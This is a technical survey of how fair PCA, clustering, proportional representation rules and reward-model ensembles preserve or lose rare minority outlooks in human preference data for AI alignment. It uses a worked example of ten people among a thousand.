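| What the method does | Axis it keeps beside the religious one | Loss for the ten | Loss for the other 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
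| Minimises total error (ordinary PCA) | Economic | 93σ² | 0 |
| Maximises the smallest variance retained for any group | Economic | 93σ² | 0 |
| Minimises the largest loss (Fair PCA) | The ten's, tilted by 13 degrees | 4.7σ² | 4.7σ² |
| Minimises the gap in raw error | The ten's | 0 | 5σ² |
| Maximises the product of the groups' retained variances | The ten's | 0 | 5σ² |

Tantipongpipat and colleagues compare the variance rules to ideas in welfare economics. Maximising the minimum is egalitarian, and maximising the product is known as Nash social welfare. The egalitarian rule does not help the ten, although it sounds the most protective. The religious and economic axes retain 17σ² of variance for each group, and any other choice would retain less for the majority. By that standard the summary is already fair, even though it has completely lost the ten's outlook.

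In *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, Pelegrina and Duarte (2022) minimise the gap in raw error between two groups. They add a multiple of the difference between the groups' covariance matrices to the overall covariance matrix, run PCA on the result, and search for the multiple that brings the groups' errors closest together. This is simpler than solving a semidefinite program. (Their printed formula subtracts the worse-served group's matrix from the other's, which seems to be a sign error, since it would widen the gap.) The method works well for the ten people, leaving both groups with an error of 103σ².

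But Pelegrina and Duarte point out that errors can also become equal because both groups are worse off. They offer a version in which neither group's error may exceed what the worse-served group had under ordinary PCA. That prevents harm to the worse-served group but doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the method can still close the gap by raising the other group's error. If the worse-served group's answers scatter in every direction, that is the only way to close it.

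*A novel multi-objective-based approach to analyze trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Pelegrina, Brotto and colleagues, 2020) presents an even simpler method, which keeps some of the ordinary components but not necessarily the largest ones. Here it could keep the first and third. This works only if the group has a component of its own, and in a sample of this size the ten would no longer have one if they were only half as distinctive.

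In *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019) look for axes where reducing one group's loss would increase another's. Their method needs no extra dimensions, but that condition alone doesn't determine which axes to choose. In the example, every axis between the economic axis and the ten's axis satisfies it, including the one ordinary PCA chooses.

Some methods also called fair PCA have the opposite aim. They look for axes on which the groups are hard to tell apart, which may be useful for keeping an employer from inferring applicants' sex. But they would remove what makes a minority outlook distinctive.

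### Recent work on the cost of fairness

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) let the analyst choose how much fairness to buy. In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, they minimise

**total error + λ × (largest group loss)**

where total error means the weighted average over groups, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on the worst-served group. They show that, under certain conditions, the solution is ordinary PCA with extra weight on the groups that have the largest loss. They also prove that the first steps towards fairness are usually cheap: for a small λ, the largest loss falls in proportion to λ, while the total error rises only in proportion to λ².

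The ten people are an exception, which the theory allows for. Their axis is perpendicular to the other two, so tilting slightly towards it gains too little to be worthwhile. Below a λ of about 0.043, the solution is the same as ordinary PCA. Above it, the second axis turns almost all the way to theirs, and no compromise in between has only a small loss.

That calculation measures everyone's position from the overall average, as Samadi and colleagues do. Xu and colleagues assume that every group has an average of zero, and suggest centring each group on its own average if it doesn't. Here, that would remove the only difference between the ten people and everyone else, which is their average. The two groups would look identical, and the measured loss would be zero for both even though the method had dropped the ten's axis.

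Centring each group separately does no harm when groups have the same average views but connect their beliefs differently. In the earlier example of religion and redistribution, a single shared axis explained 80 percent of the variance for nine-tenths of the population and 20 percent for the rest. Fair PCA would use one of the two questions alone as its axis, which would explain 50 percent of the variance in each group. A majority that large might reasonably object to losing 30 percentage points so that the minority can gain the same amount.

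Other recent work improves the method in practical ways. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) produces nested axes, so an analyst can add a third without changing the first two. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) gives a faster algorithm, and *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025) presents another way to balance the errors of two groups. All of these methods require group labels.

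### Groups without labels

Fair PCA's most serious limit is that it needs group labels, and PAFO needs them too during training. Surveys usually record religion, sex and education, but an outlook may not follow any of these. If the ten people belong to a recorded denomination of 100 members and the other 90 share the majority's views, Fair PCA can protect only the denomination's average. Its second axis would then lie about halfway between the economic axis and the ten people's own axis, so the summary would still lose about half of what distinguishes them.

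Treating every person as a separate group would avoid the need for labels, but it would shift the axes towards whoever they fit worst, and that person may have ticked boxes at random. This would happen because a single axis can reproduce any one person's answers exactly, so each person's loss would equal their raw error. Robust versions of PCA instead limit the influence of people far from the rest. This protects the summary from careless answers but can make a rare outlook even less visible, because robust PCA, like the first approach, cannot distinguish an unusual outlook from an error.

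### Estimating an axis from ten people

Even with a correct label, a very small group provides little information about its own axis. The random error in the ten people's average answers has a total squared size of about 100 × σ²/10 = 10σ², compared with 100σ² for the real difference. An axis drawn through their average would therefore be about 18 degrees off, or about 30 degrees off with only three people.

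Fair PCA also has to estimate the group's own best axes, because it measures the group's loss against them. With ten people and 100 questions, the largest component of pure noise has a sample variance of about (1 + √10)²σ² = 17σ², more than the true variance of the religious axis. The estimated axes will partly fit this noise, so the group's loss will look larger than it is, and the method may distort the shared axes to reduce it.

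A bigger survey helps a small group only if it reaches more of that group's members. Xu and colleagues' accuracy bounds depend on whichever group is hardest to estimate, regardless of the survey's total size. The smallest group in their main simulations has 100 members. Kamani and colleagues see the shortage of data as a reason to learn one set of axes for everyone, since estimates for a small group can then draw on data from the others. This helps with the axes the small group shares with the others, but not with the axis on which it differs.

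### Equal loss is not equal moral weight

Samadi and colleagues distinguish how data represent people from what goods or opportunities people receive, and their method addresses only the first. Putting the ten people's axis on a chart gives them no influence over a decision.

Equal loss is not a moral standard, because it is calculated without regard to what a group believes or what its members have at stake. Someone still has to decide which groups to label, and any group left off the list gets no protection. Fair PCA can help describe certain people accurately once someone has judged that they deserve it.

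### Simpler options

An analyst who can identify the ten people can get most of the benefit by giving them more weight before calculating the axes. Once each of the ten counts a little over five times as much as anyone else, their axis explains more of the weighted variance than the economic one. The other 990 then have a loss of about 5σ², nearly the same as under Fair PCA, and the axis has no misleading tilt. But slightly smaller weights bring no benefit. Giving groups equal total weight also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as the sample with equal numbers of men and women showed.

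With reweighting, an analyst must still choose between the ten's axis and the economic one. Keeping a third component avoids this choice, and both groups are then represented as well as they would be by their own best three axes. If a chart or model has room for a third axis, keeping it is clearly better than making two axes fairer, and it doesn't require group labels. This is less practical when many larger components come before the group's own. In that case, an analyst who has group labels can add one axis that runs between the group's average and everyone else's.

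Reporting each person's reconstruction error beside the summary takes almost no extra work. Kassab and colleagues warn that even a fairer method can increase the error for some individuals, and recommend measuring fairness whichever method is used. Individual errors can reveal an unlabelled minority that group averages would miss. Under the two ordinary axes, most people in the example have an error of about 98σ², give or take 14σ², while the ten have about 196σ². If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a list of everyone above 154σ² would include nearly all of the ten and, on average, fewer than one of the others. If the ten were half as far from the others, their errors would average about 122σ² and would mostly be hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

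Careless respondents whose answers are twice as noisy as other people's would also have an error of about 196σ². To distinguish them from the ten, the analyst can subtract each person's rebuilt answers from their real ones and check whether the differences are correlated across people. For any two of the ten, the correlation would be about 0.5, because both people depart from the summary in the same way. For two careless people, it would be about zero, give or take 0.1. The differences for someone with an idiosyncratic outlook wouldn't correlate with anyone else's either, so the analyst would have to ask that person the questions again to tell whether they were careless.

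## Do clusters keep the outlooks that shared axes lose?

Clusters can keep the outlooks that shared axes lose, but k-means, the most common clustering method, misses small groups for the same reason PCA does. Other methods can guarantee a group its own cluster without knowing who belongs to it, but only if the group is large enough.

### What a cluster preserves

Cluster-based pluralism represents a population by several typical outlooks instead of by positions on shared axes. Each cluster's centre is usually its members' average answer to every question, so it records a combination of answers. One centre could combine religious devotion with permissive views on abortion, as person C does, whereas a single axis loses that combination.

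According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who want to represent several perspectives typically group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a separate reward model to each group. This avoids the main limit of a shared reward basis, because a model trained only on users who care about religious dietary rules, for example, can use any feature of the text.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as a compromise between one reward model for everybody, which fits many people badly, and one for each person, which is impractical. But a cluster's model gives every member the same scores, and if the cluster is small, the model has little data to learn from.

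### K-means and the ten people

K-means places k centres so as to minimise the total squared distance between people and their nearest centre. If a group makes up a share p of n people and differs from the rest by δ, giving it a separate centre reduces that total by

**n · p(1 − p)‖δ‖²**

The saving equals the variance the group adds multiplied by the number of people. For the ten people in a thousand, it is 1,000 × 0.0099 × 100σ² = 990σ².

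Splitting everyone into a more devout half and a more secular half reduces the total squared error far more. The variance along the religious axis is 11σ², including noise. If positions on it follow a normal distribution, each half's average lies about 0.8 standard deviations from the overall average, so the split removes 2/π, or about 64 percent, of that variance. The total reduction is 1,000 × 0.64 × 11σ², or about 7,000σ².

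| What two centres separate | Squared error saved |
|---|---|
| More devout from more secular people | 7,000σ² |
| Economic left from economic right | 3,800σ² |
| The ten people from the other 990 | 990σ² |

With two centres, k-means therefore divides the population by religion and splits the ten between the two halves. With four, it can make both of the larger splits, which reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by about 10,800σ². Each further centre for the majority reduces it by around 1,000σ² or less, so by a rough calculation the best arrangement first gives the ten their own centre when the total is somewhere from five to seven. PCA needs only three components to keep their axis.

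Even with seven centres, k-means may fail to find the best arrangement. The usual algorithm starts from randomly chosen people and improves the centres step by step, so it will probably miss the ten unless one of them is a starting point. The chance that one of them is chosen is about 7 percent, so an analyst would need to rerun the algorithm many times.

### Clustering after PCA

Ding and He (2004), in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, explain why the two methods behave so similarly. With two clusters, give each person i a number qᵢ, which is the same for everyone in a cluster. Scale the numbers so that they add up to zero and their squares add up to one. The squared error that the clusters save is then

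**‖Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ‖²**

where xᵢ is the person's row of centred answers. K-means looks for the division into two groups that makes this as large as possible. If each person could instead have any number, the best choice would be their score on the first principal component, rescaled. PCA therefore solves a looser version of the k-means problem, and for k clusters the looser solution uses the first k − 1 components.

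This also limits how much k-means can reduce the squared error. Two clusters can reduce it by at most n times the variance of the first component. In the example, that limit is 11,000σ², and the actual reduction is 7,000σ². On gene-activity and newsgroup data, the bounds that Ding and He calculated were within 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the best values.

Analysts often run PCA first and then cluster people by their positions on the retained axes, as Polis does. This makes k-means only slightly worse at minimizing within-cluster variance, because it relies mostly on the leading components anyway. But clustering can't recover the information in the dropped axes. Any method given only the two-axis chart has to treat one of the ten exactly like an ordinary person at the same position. Adding clusters only divides the chart into smaller regions, each of which mixes the ten with everyone else.

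An analyst who has kept the full answers can do better by looking for people who depart from the two main axes in the same way, as the ten do, instead of minimising total error. If the analyst subtracts those axes and links every pair of people whose remaining answers have a correlation above 0.4, about 40 of the 45 pairs among the ten would be linked, along with roughly ten of the other half a million pairs. The ten would stand out as a densely linked group because the method does not depend on how much of the total variance they account for.

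The method needs long questionnaires that everyone has completed, and these are rare in preference data for AI systems. It also needs a distinctive group. If the ten were half as far from everyone else, their correlations would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.2, and tens of thousands of ordinary pairs reach that level by chance.

### Guarantees based on group size

K-means can neglect large groups too, if their members are close together. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes a city choosing sites for three parks. A third of the residents live in a sprawling suburb, and the rest in two small, dense districts that are close to each other but far from the suburb. Minimising total distance puts two parks in the suburb and makes the two districts share one, because the long distances within the suburb dominate the total.

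They propose a rule based on numbers of people instead. With n people and k centres, any group of at least n/k people is entitled to a centre. A set of centres is proportional if no other possible centre would be closer to all the members of such a group. In the city, this puts one park in each area. Unlike Fair PCA, the rule needs no group labels, because it applies to every group of that size or larger, including groups nobody has identified.

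A perfectly proportional solution does not always exist. Chen and colleagues imagine three people in each of two distant places, with three centres in total, so any two people are entitled to one. One of the places gets at most one centre. The preferences of its three residents among three possible sites form a cycle, so wherever the centre goes, two of them would be twice as close to another site.

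The usual remedy is to count a group's complaint only if its alternative is closer by more than some factor. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, grows a circle around every possible centre at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people who don't yet have a centre, the algorithm opens a centre there and assigns those people to it. No entitled group can then find an alternative more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times closer for all its members. The best factor that can be guaranteed for every data set is unknown, but Cookson, Deltl and Oh used a computer search to show that it is at least 2.15 (*Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, 2026).

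The entitlement depends on a group's share of the population, which must be at least 1/k:

| Number of centres (k) | Smallest entitled group among 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 |

The ten people therefore have no guarantee unless there are at least 100 centres. Some voting systems use a slightly lower threshold, the Droop quota, which requires more than n/(k + 1) people, but the ten would still need 100 centres. A group making up one in a thousand people would need 1,000.

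Even 100 centres may not protect the ten if the guarantee is only approximate. A member of the ten is typically 14.6σ from the overall average and 10.7σ from the group's own average, so a centre of their own would be only about 1.4 times closer. The difference is small because most of each distance is noise in that person's answers. Under the guarantee, the ten could complain only at a factor of 2.41. Chen and colleagues report that their search method consistently finds nearly proportional solutions in practice, so the result may often be better than the guarantee.

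Proportionality can also make things worse for people who resemble nobody else. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, six people share three centres. Two are at one point, two are at a point nearby, and the other two are each alone and very far from everyone. Each pair is entitled to a centre, which leaves only one for the two distant individuals. K-means would instead give each distant individual a centre and have the pairs share the third. Chen and colleagues count this robustness to outliers as an advantage of their rule, but like robust PCA, it doesn't distinguish a careless respondent from someone with a sincere idiosyncratic outlook.

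The rule assumes that people care only about their nearest centre, which is reasonable for parks but not for representatives who vote. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) gives an example with eleven centres, where a large group is entitled by its size to ten and a small group to one. Giving the large group one and the small group ten still satisfies Chen and colleagues' definition, because everyone has a centre at their own location. If the centres were reward models that voted on each response, the small group would win every vote.

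### Representing many rankings by a few

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study proportionality for rankings, which are closer to what a reward model learns. They start with n people's rankings of the same options, such as possible responses to a prompt, and look for k rankings to represent them. The k rankings might become separate reward models or the members of a jury. They define three kinds of proportionality, where t is any whole number from 1 to k:

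| Kind | If at least t · n/k people … | … then at least t of the k rankings must | Always achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | place an option in their top ℓ | place it in their top ℓ | Yes |
| Pairwise | prefer option A to option B | put A above B | No |
| Solid coalitions | have the same set of options at the top, in any order | have that set at the top | Yes |

Suppose two rankings must represent four people, so any pattern that two people share must appear at least once. Two people rank three options in the order ABC, one in the order BCA, and one in the order CAB. The rankings BAC and CAB satisfy pairwise proportionality, but neither puts A first, although half the people do. The rankings ACB and CBA satisfy positional proportionality, but nobody holds either of them. Preserving how often each option appears near the top can therefore replace people's actual outlooks with invented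 ones.

Requiring the k rankings to come from real people would prevent this, but Halpern, Liu and colleagues give an example with four people and six options in which no pair of the original rankings satisfies any of the three conditions. They prove that positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can each always be achieved without that requirement, and they give a fast algorithm for each.

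Pairwise proportionality can be impossible to achieve with any number of representatives k from two up, if there are at least k + 2 people. With four people and two representatives, a preference all four people share has to appear in both representatives' rankings, and one that two or three share has to appear in at least one. The proof gives an example with 24 options in which these requirements form cycles that no two rankings can satisfy. An exhaustive search with four people, two representatives and up to seven options found no failures, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

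The condition can always be met when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. It can also be met when the people can be lined up so that, for any two options, opinion switches at most once along the line. Both patterns are one-dimensional, and a minority whose views cut across the majority's main disagreement can break them. The guarantee is therefore least certain for the outlooks that truncation tends to lose.

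Weakening the condition doesn't necessarily help. If a preference needed twice as many supporters before it had to appear, giving half the representatives an arbitrary ranking and the other half its reverse would satisfy the condition without consulting anyone.

The n/k threshold applies to all three conditions, so a group of ten people in 1,000 again qualifies only if there are at least 100 representatives. To benefit from the solid-coalition rule, the ten must also agree on which options belong at the top. The threshold is high partly because every representative counts equally. Clusters can differ in size, so a cluster of ten people could carry 1 percent of the weight even if there were only seven clusters, but no proportionality rule requires anyone to create that cluster. Halpern, Liu and colleagues also note that annotators often supply a few scattered comparisons instead of complete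 rankings, and leave open how to keep the guarantees in that case.

### Reward models for clusters of users

The most encouraging figures come from P-GenRM, a personalised reward model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built at the Chinese company Alibaba. It writes a description of what a user seems to want in a given situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores responses against them. K-means clustering groups the descriptions into 50 prototypes. When scoring a response, the system can also use the preferences of similar users with the same prototype.

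On PRISM, the prototypes contained between 18 and 930 samples each, with a median of 105. P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.32 percent when every sample counted equally and 65.21 percent when every prototype did. If it were much less accurate for small groups than for large ones, the second figure should be clearly lower. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fell from 63.4 to 60.6 percent on the same comparison, so P-GenRM's accuracy seems to be more even across common and rare kinds of preference.

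However, the clusters may not be the reason for this evenness. Zhang and colleagues report the same accuracy, 0.6532, for P-GenRM before it uses similar users' preferences, so the evenness probably comes from describing each user individually. Those preferences helped as a supplement to the user's own history but not as a replacement for it. Adding the preferences of four similar users to eight scorings based on that history raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.8 to 67.5 percent, while relying on eight similar users alone lowered it to 57.7 percent.

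The prototypes also group samples rather than people, and one person's samples can fall under several prototypes. A small prototype therefore represents a rare kind of preference in a particular situation, not necessarily a minority with a shared outlook. A failure in one prototype would barely change the average: if accuracy were 20 points lower for one of 50 prototypes, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. And if P-GenRM misdescribed a minority's preferences as ordinary ones, they would end up in a large prototype and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

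Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested separate reward models more directly in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses, sorted them into three clusters with k-means, and trained a reward model on each cluster. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 percent with a single model to 67.9 percent with the three models, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

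This is good evidence that separate models help when groups want incompatible things. It does not show whether separate models help small groups, because all three groups had 20 members, although the paper calls two of them minorities. Each group supplied about 320 comparisons. If ten people in a thousand made comparisons at the same rate, they would supply about 160, and the same kind of reward model would have to learn 768 weights from those.

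Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, used few clusters to limit safety testing. Robots such as powered exoskeletons need this testing before people can use them, and testing a separate control policy for every user would be too expensive. Their method, PREC, alternates between assigning users to clusters and updating each cluster's reward model, then trains one policy per cluster.

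The experiments with PREC used simulated walking and running robots and 30 scripted users, who labelled short clips of movement as good or bad. With three or five clusters, PREC did better than either a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user, both on average and for the worst-off 30 percent of users. Individual policies did worse because each user had labelled only 50 or 100 clips. Pooling similar users' labels gave each reward model more to learn from, so compression here helped the people it might have been expected to harm.

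But the worst-off 30 percent are nine of the 30 users, and they may not share an outlook. Each user's preferences were also a weighted mixture of the same three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, so no user could care about anything else. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC on real people.

PREC's remedy for overfitting in small clusters would also work poorly for a tiny minority. It gives every user a small weight in every cluster, so that a cluster with few members isn't fitted only to their data. With a weight of 0.01 and a cluster of six among 30 users, the 24 outsiders together count for about a quarter of one member. In a population of 1,000 with a cluster of ten, the 990 outsiders would count for 9.9 members, almost as much as the ten members. The weight would have to shrink with the group's share of the population, which would bring back the overfitting it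 is meant to prevent.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shortage of data during a later stage of training. One method it compares uses a single batch of examples to estimate how much rewards vary within each cluster. That method kept the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters small but was less accurate overall, which the paper links to batches with too few examples from rare clusters.

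A separate reward may not be enough either, because training still penalises departures from the original model, known as the reference model. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this model tends to reproduce majority behaviour. It uses clustering to create separate majority and minority reference models, so that the penalty doesn't pull responses for minority users back towards the majority's preferences.

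### Where clusters mislead

The number of clusters can determine whether a minority gets its own. Kim and colleagues leave that number to whoever deploys the robot. Gopinadh and colleagues chose the number that gave the clearest separation between clusters. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 prototypes after using PCA to check how much of the variation in users' preferences different numbers of dimensions retained. Their choice therefore also relied on variance explained, although 50 clusters still leave more room for small groups than two axes do.

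The boundaries between clusters can also be artificial. In the example, religious views vary smoothly from devout to secular, but k-means with two centres still divides people in the middle. Two people just either side of that line have almost the same views but would get different reward models. The "Moderates" mixture model also found distinct types in simulated data that contained none. Even when Gopinadh and colleagues planted three real groups, their clusters matched the groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

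A useful check is to assign people to clusters at random and see whether the benefits of clustering disappear. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* did this with ten clusters and found that the gains depended on how well the clusters grouped people, not just on having clusters. This shows that the grouping is useful for prediction, but it doesn't prove that the clusters are separate communities, because dividing a continuous population into groups can also be useful.

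People also belong to several groups at once. A devout wheelchair user with left-wing economic views may have something in common with three clusters, but k-means assigns each person to only one. Making a cluster for every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in the example.

Partial membership avoids this problem. PAL, which Zhang and colleagues compare with their own method, represents each user as a mixture of typical preferences. But if a user's reward is a weighted sum of the clusters' rewards, those rewards form a shared basis with the same limit as before. P-GenRM addresses a different part of the problem by letting a person's prototype change with the situation. In one of its examples, a PRISM user wanted specific suggestions about music but openness to several points of view on moral responsibility.

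Someone with an idiosyncratic outlook may fit no cluster. K-means still assigns them to the nearest centre, however far away it is, so a system that uses clusters should record that distance and rely less on the cluster when the distance is large. It can use the person's own past choices instead, and a few may be enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8 percent with one past choice per user, 64.6 percent with two and 72.7 percent with three. A fourth did not improve it further.

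## Does keeping the full distribution of views protect rare ones?

Keeping the full distribution can let people encounter rare views, but it gives those views little influence over decisions, and current methods often lose them anyway. This approach, called distributional pluralism, is attractive because in principle it has no minimum group size, whereas only groups above a certain size are guaranteed a cluster. A system that matched a population's full distribution of views would express a view held by ten people in a thousand in about 1 percent of its answers.

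### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes distributional pluralism alongside two alternatives. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

| Form | What the system does | What an outlook held by 1 percent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers together | A place in every relevant answer, if someone judges it reasonable |
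| Steerable | Answers from whichever outlook the user asks for | Full expression for users who ask for it, and none for anyone else |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population would | About one answer in a hundred |

Distributional pluralism represents the group accurately but serves its members badly. If the system draws each answer at random, each of the ten people gets an answer that reflects their own outlook about once in a hundred tries, while someone in a 60 percent majority gets one about 60 times. The main benefit goes to other users, who occasionally see a view they would not have looked for. Matching the population is also a poor aim for factual questions. If 1 percent of people believe that a useless remedy cures cancer, a system that matched the population would recommend it to one patient in a hundred.

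Steerability serves the ten people best if the system understands their outlook. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. The problem is probably worse for an outlook that few people have written about. Overton pluralism doesn't depend on how many people hold a view, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and an answer can include only a limited number of them.

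### How closely models match the spread of opinion

Language models start out with less varied preferences than people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison from the Community Alignment dataset project, in which the preferences of 21 models varied significantly less than those of people in five countries.

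*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to provide all three forms of pluralism. For each question, the system picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31 drawn from psychology, moral philosophy, studies of culture and AI safety. It then generates a response for each value by shifting a model's internal activity towards that value. A second model then summarises the responses, picks the one that fits a requested value, or combines them into a distribution of answers.

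On a set of health questions, the summaries covered between 31 and 44 percent of the values they should have reflected, depending on which of seven models wrote them. The unmodified models covered between 19 and 39 percent. A rival method also reached 44 percent with one model, so even the best summaries left out more than half of the relevant values. The models were small and mostly older, and newer ones may do better. Choosing values by relevance helps a rare outlook in one way, since it doesn't matter how many people hold it. But the outlook must already be on the list, and a value ranked seventh or lower for relevance gets no response.

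Zheng and colleagues tested distributional pluralism by measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's answers and people's, where zero is a perfect match. On general opinion questions, VISPA's average distance was 0.25, compared with 0.38 and 0.56 for two earlier methods. The match is still loose, since 0.25 is roughly the distance between an even split and an 80–20 split.

An average distance also reveals little about rare answers. If a model is perfect except that it never gives an answer that 1 percent of people give, the distance is only about 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the units. Turning an even split into 58–42 has the same effect. A model could therefore omit every 1 percent view and still score far better than VISPA. To track rare answers, researchers would have to report separately how often models give them.

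### A small set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose a way to build disagreement into training. Instead of one reward model, they train a small set, or ensemble, and give each member a weight. Every reward function votes for whichever of two responses it scores higher, and the weights of those that prefer response A add up to a predicted share:

**predicted share for A = α₁ · [r₁ prefers A] + α₂ · [r₂ prefers A] + …**

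Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't, and the weights α add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the predicted share matches the share of annotators who prefer A. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two shares across comparisons is at most ε. Developers can then train a separate AI system on each reward function and show users several answers, let them choose a system, or pick one at random according to the weights.

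This method doesn't require group labels or a record of which choices came from the same person. It only requires several people to judge each comparison, so that there is a share to match.

However many people there are, there is always an ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions that predicts their preferences with an average squared error of at most ε. In the proof, k annotators are drawn at random and their individual reward functions are weighted equally. If a share p of the population prefers A, the squared error in the predicted share averages p(1 − p)/k over all possible draws, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must have an error no larger than this average.

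Eight reward functions, for instance, can keep the average squared error to 1/32, which corresponds to a typical error of 18 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical error of one point would take 2,500 reward functions. Even when a good ensemble exists, it may be hard to find. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, contrary to a famous conjecture in computer science.

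They therefore use an approximate procedure. They train the first reward model on the observed shares instead of on the majority's choices, and calculate how far its predictions miss. They train the next model on those misses, readjust all the weights, and repeat. They tried this with ensembles of up to eight on four datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges per comparison | Average share choosing the majority's option |
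|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On prompts held back from training, two to four reward functions were enough to beat the best possible single reward function on every dataset, and improvement levelled off at around six. The reward functions also ranked responses differently from one another. But a single reward function is easy to beat, because under this definition it can only predict that 0 or 100 percent of people will prefer a response. When people split 63 to 37, its prediction is off by at least 37 percentage points.

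### What a small ensemble leaves out

Suppose 1 percent of people disagree with everyone else about a comparison. An ensemble that ignores them predicts a share of 0 instead of 1 percent, so its squared error is 0.01² = 0.0001. Ignoring a group of 10 percent would give a squared error of 0.01, a hundred times as much. In PCA, a group of 10 percent adds only about nine times as much variance as an equally distinctive group of 1 percent. Pairwise calibration is therefore even less sensitive to small groups than variance explained is.

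The ensemble could include the ten people's outlook without overstating it, because its reward functions can have different weights. Theirs could have a weight of 0.01, whereas equal weights would require at least 100 functions, as proportional clustering does. But the procedure adds whichever function reduces the error most, and one for the ten people would reduce it by at most 0.0001, so a function reflecting almost any disagreement between larger groups would be added first. This may be one reason the improvement stops at around six functions, although the datasets may also contain few rare outlooks.

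Rare views are hard to detect in the data in any case. With four judges per comparison, about 96 percent of comparisons include none of the ten people. When one of them takes part, their view appears to belong to a quarter of the population. The random error this causes averages about 0.0025, or 25 times what the ensemble could gain by representing them. A model would have to recognise the same rare pattern across very many comparisons, and without annotators' identities it can't tell that the scattered dissenting votes came from the same few people.

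Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues see some exclusion as desirable. They worry that an ensemble could contain extreme reward functions, so they calculate how often each one disagrees with a random annotator, and prove that removing the worst outliers need not reduce calibration much. They define an outlier relative to the reward function that disagrees least. If that function disagrees with a random annotator on 10 percent of comparisons, then at one setting of their rule, with a calibration error of 0.0001, any function that disagrees on more than 34 percent would be an outlier. If the ten people disagree with others about half the time, the rule would remove their outlook, regardless of its content.

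Like truncation, this rule would be a poor substitute for a moral floor, because it removes outlooks for being unusual rather than cruel. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also give a better reason to keep ensembles small: tailoring systems too closely to each user could reinforce prejudices and create echo chambers. That is a reason to limit how many systems a developer trains, but not to choose them by popularity.

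### Keeping raters' disagreement in the training data

A simpler approach is to train one model on everyone's ratings without settling their disagreements first. Ali and colleagues tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, on a five-point scale, for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and the raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses.

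The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the trained models' output, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 responses. These were the average changes in toxicity compared with the same models before training:

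| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept all ratings | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment provides little support for the second. Averaging also removes the disagreement, as it does in national surveys, yet it worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings. The advantage over majority voting may come from using every rater's judgement of how toxic a response is, whether or not the spread of ratings is kept.

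The methods also used different amounts of data. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, which could explain much of that method's weak result. Averaging and majority voting each produce at most one rating per response, so their difference is harder to attribute to the amount of data.

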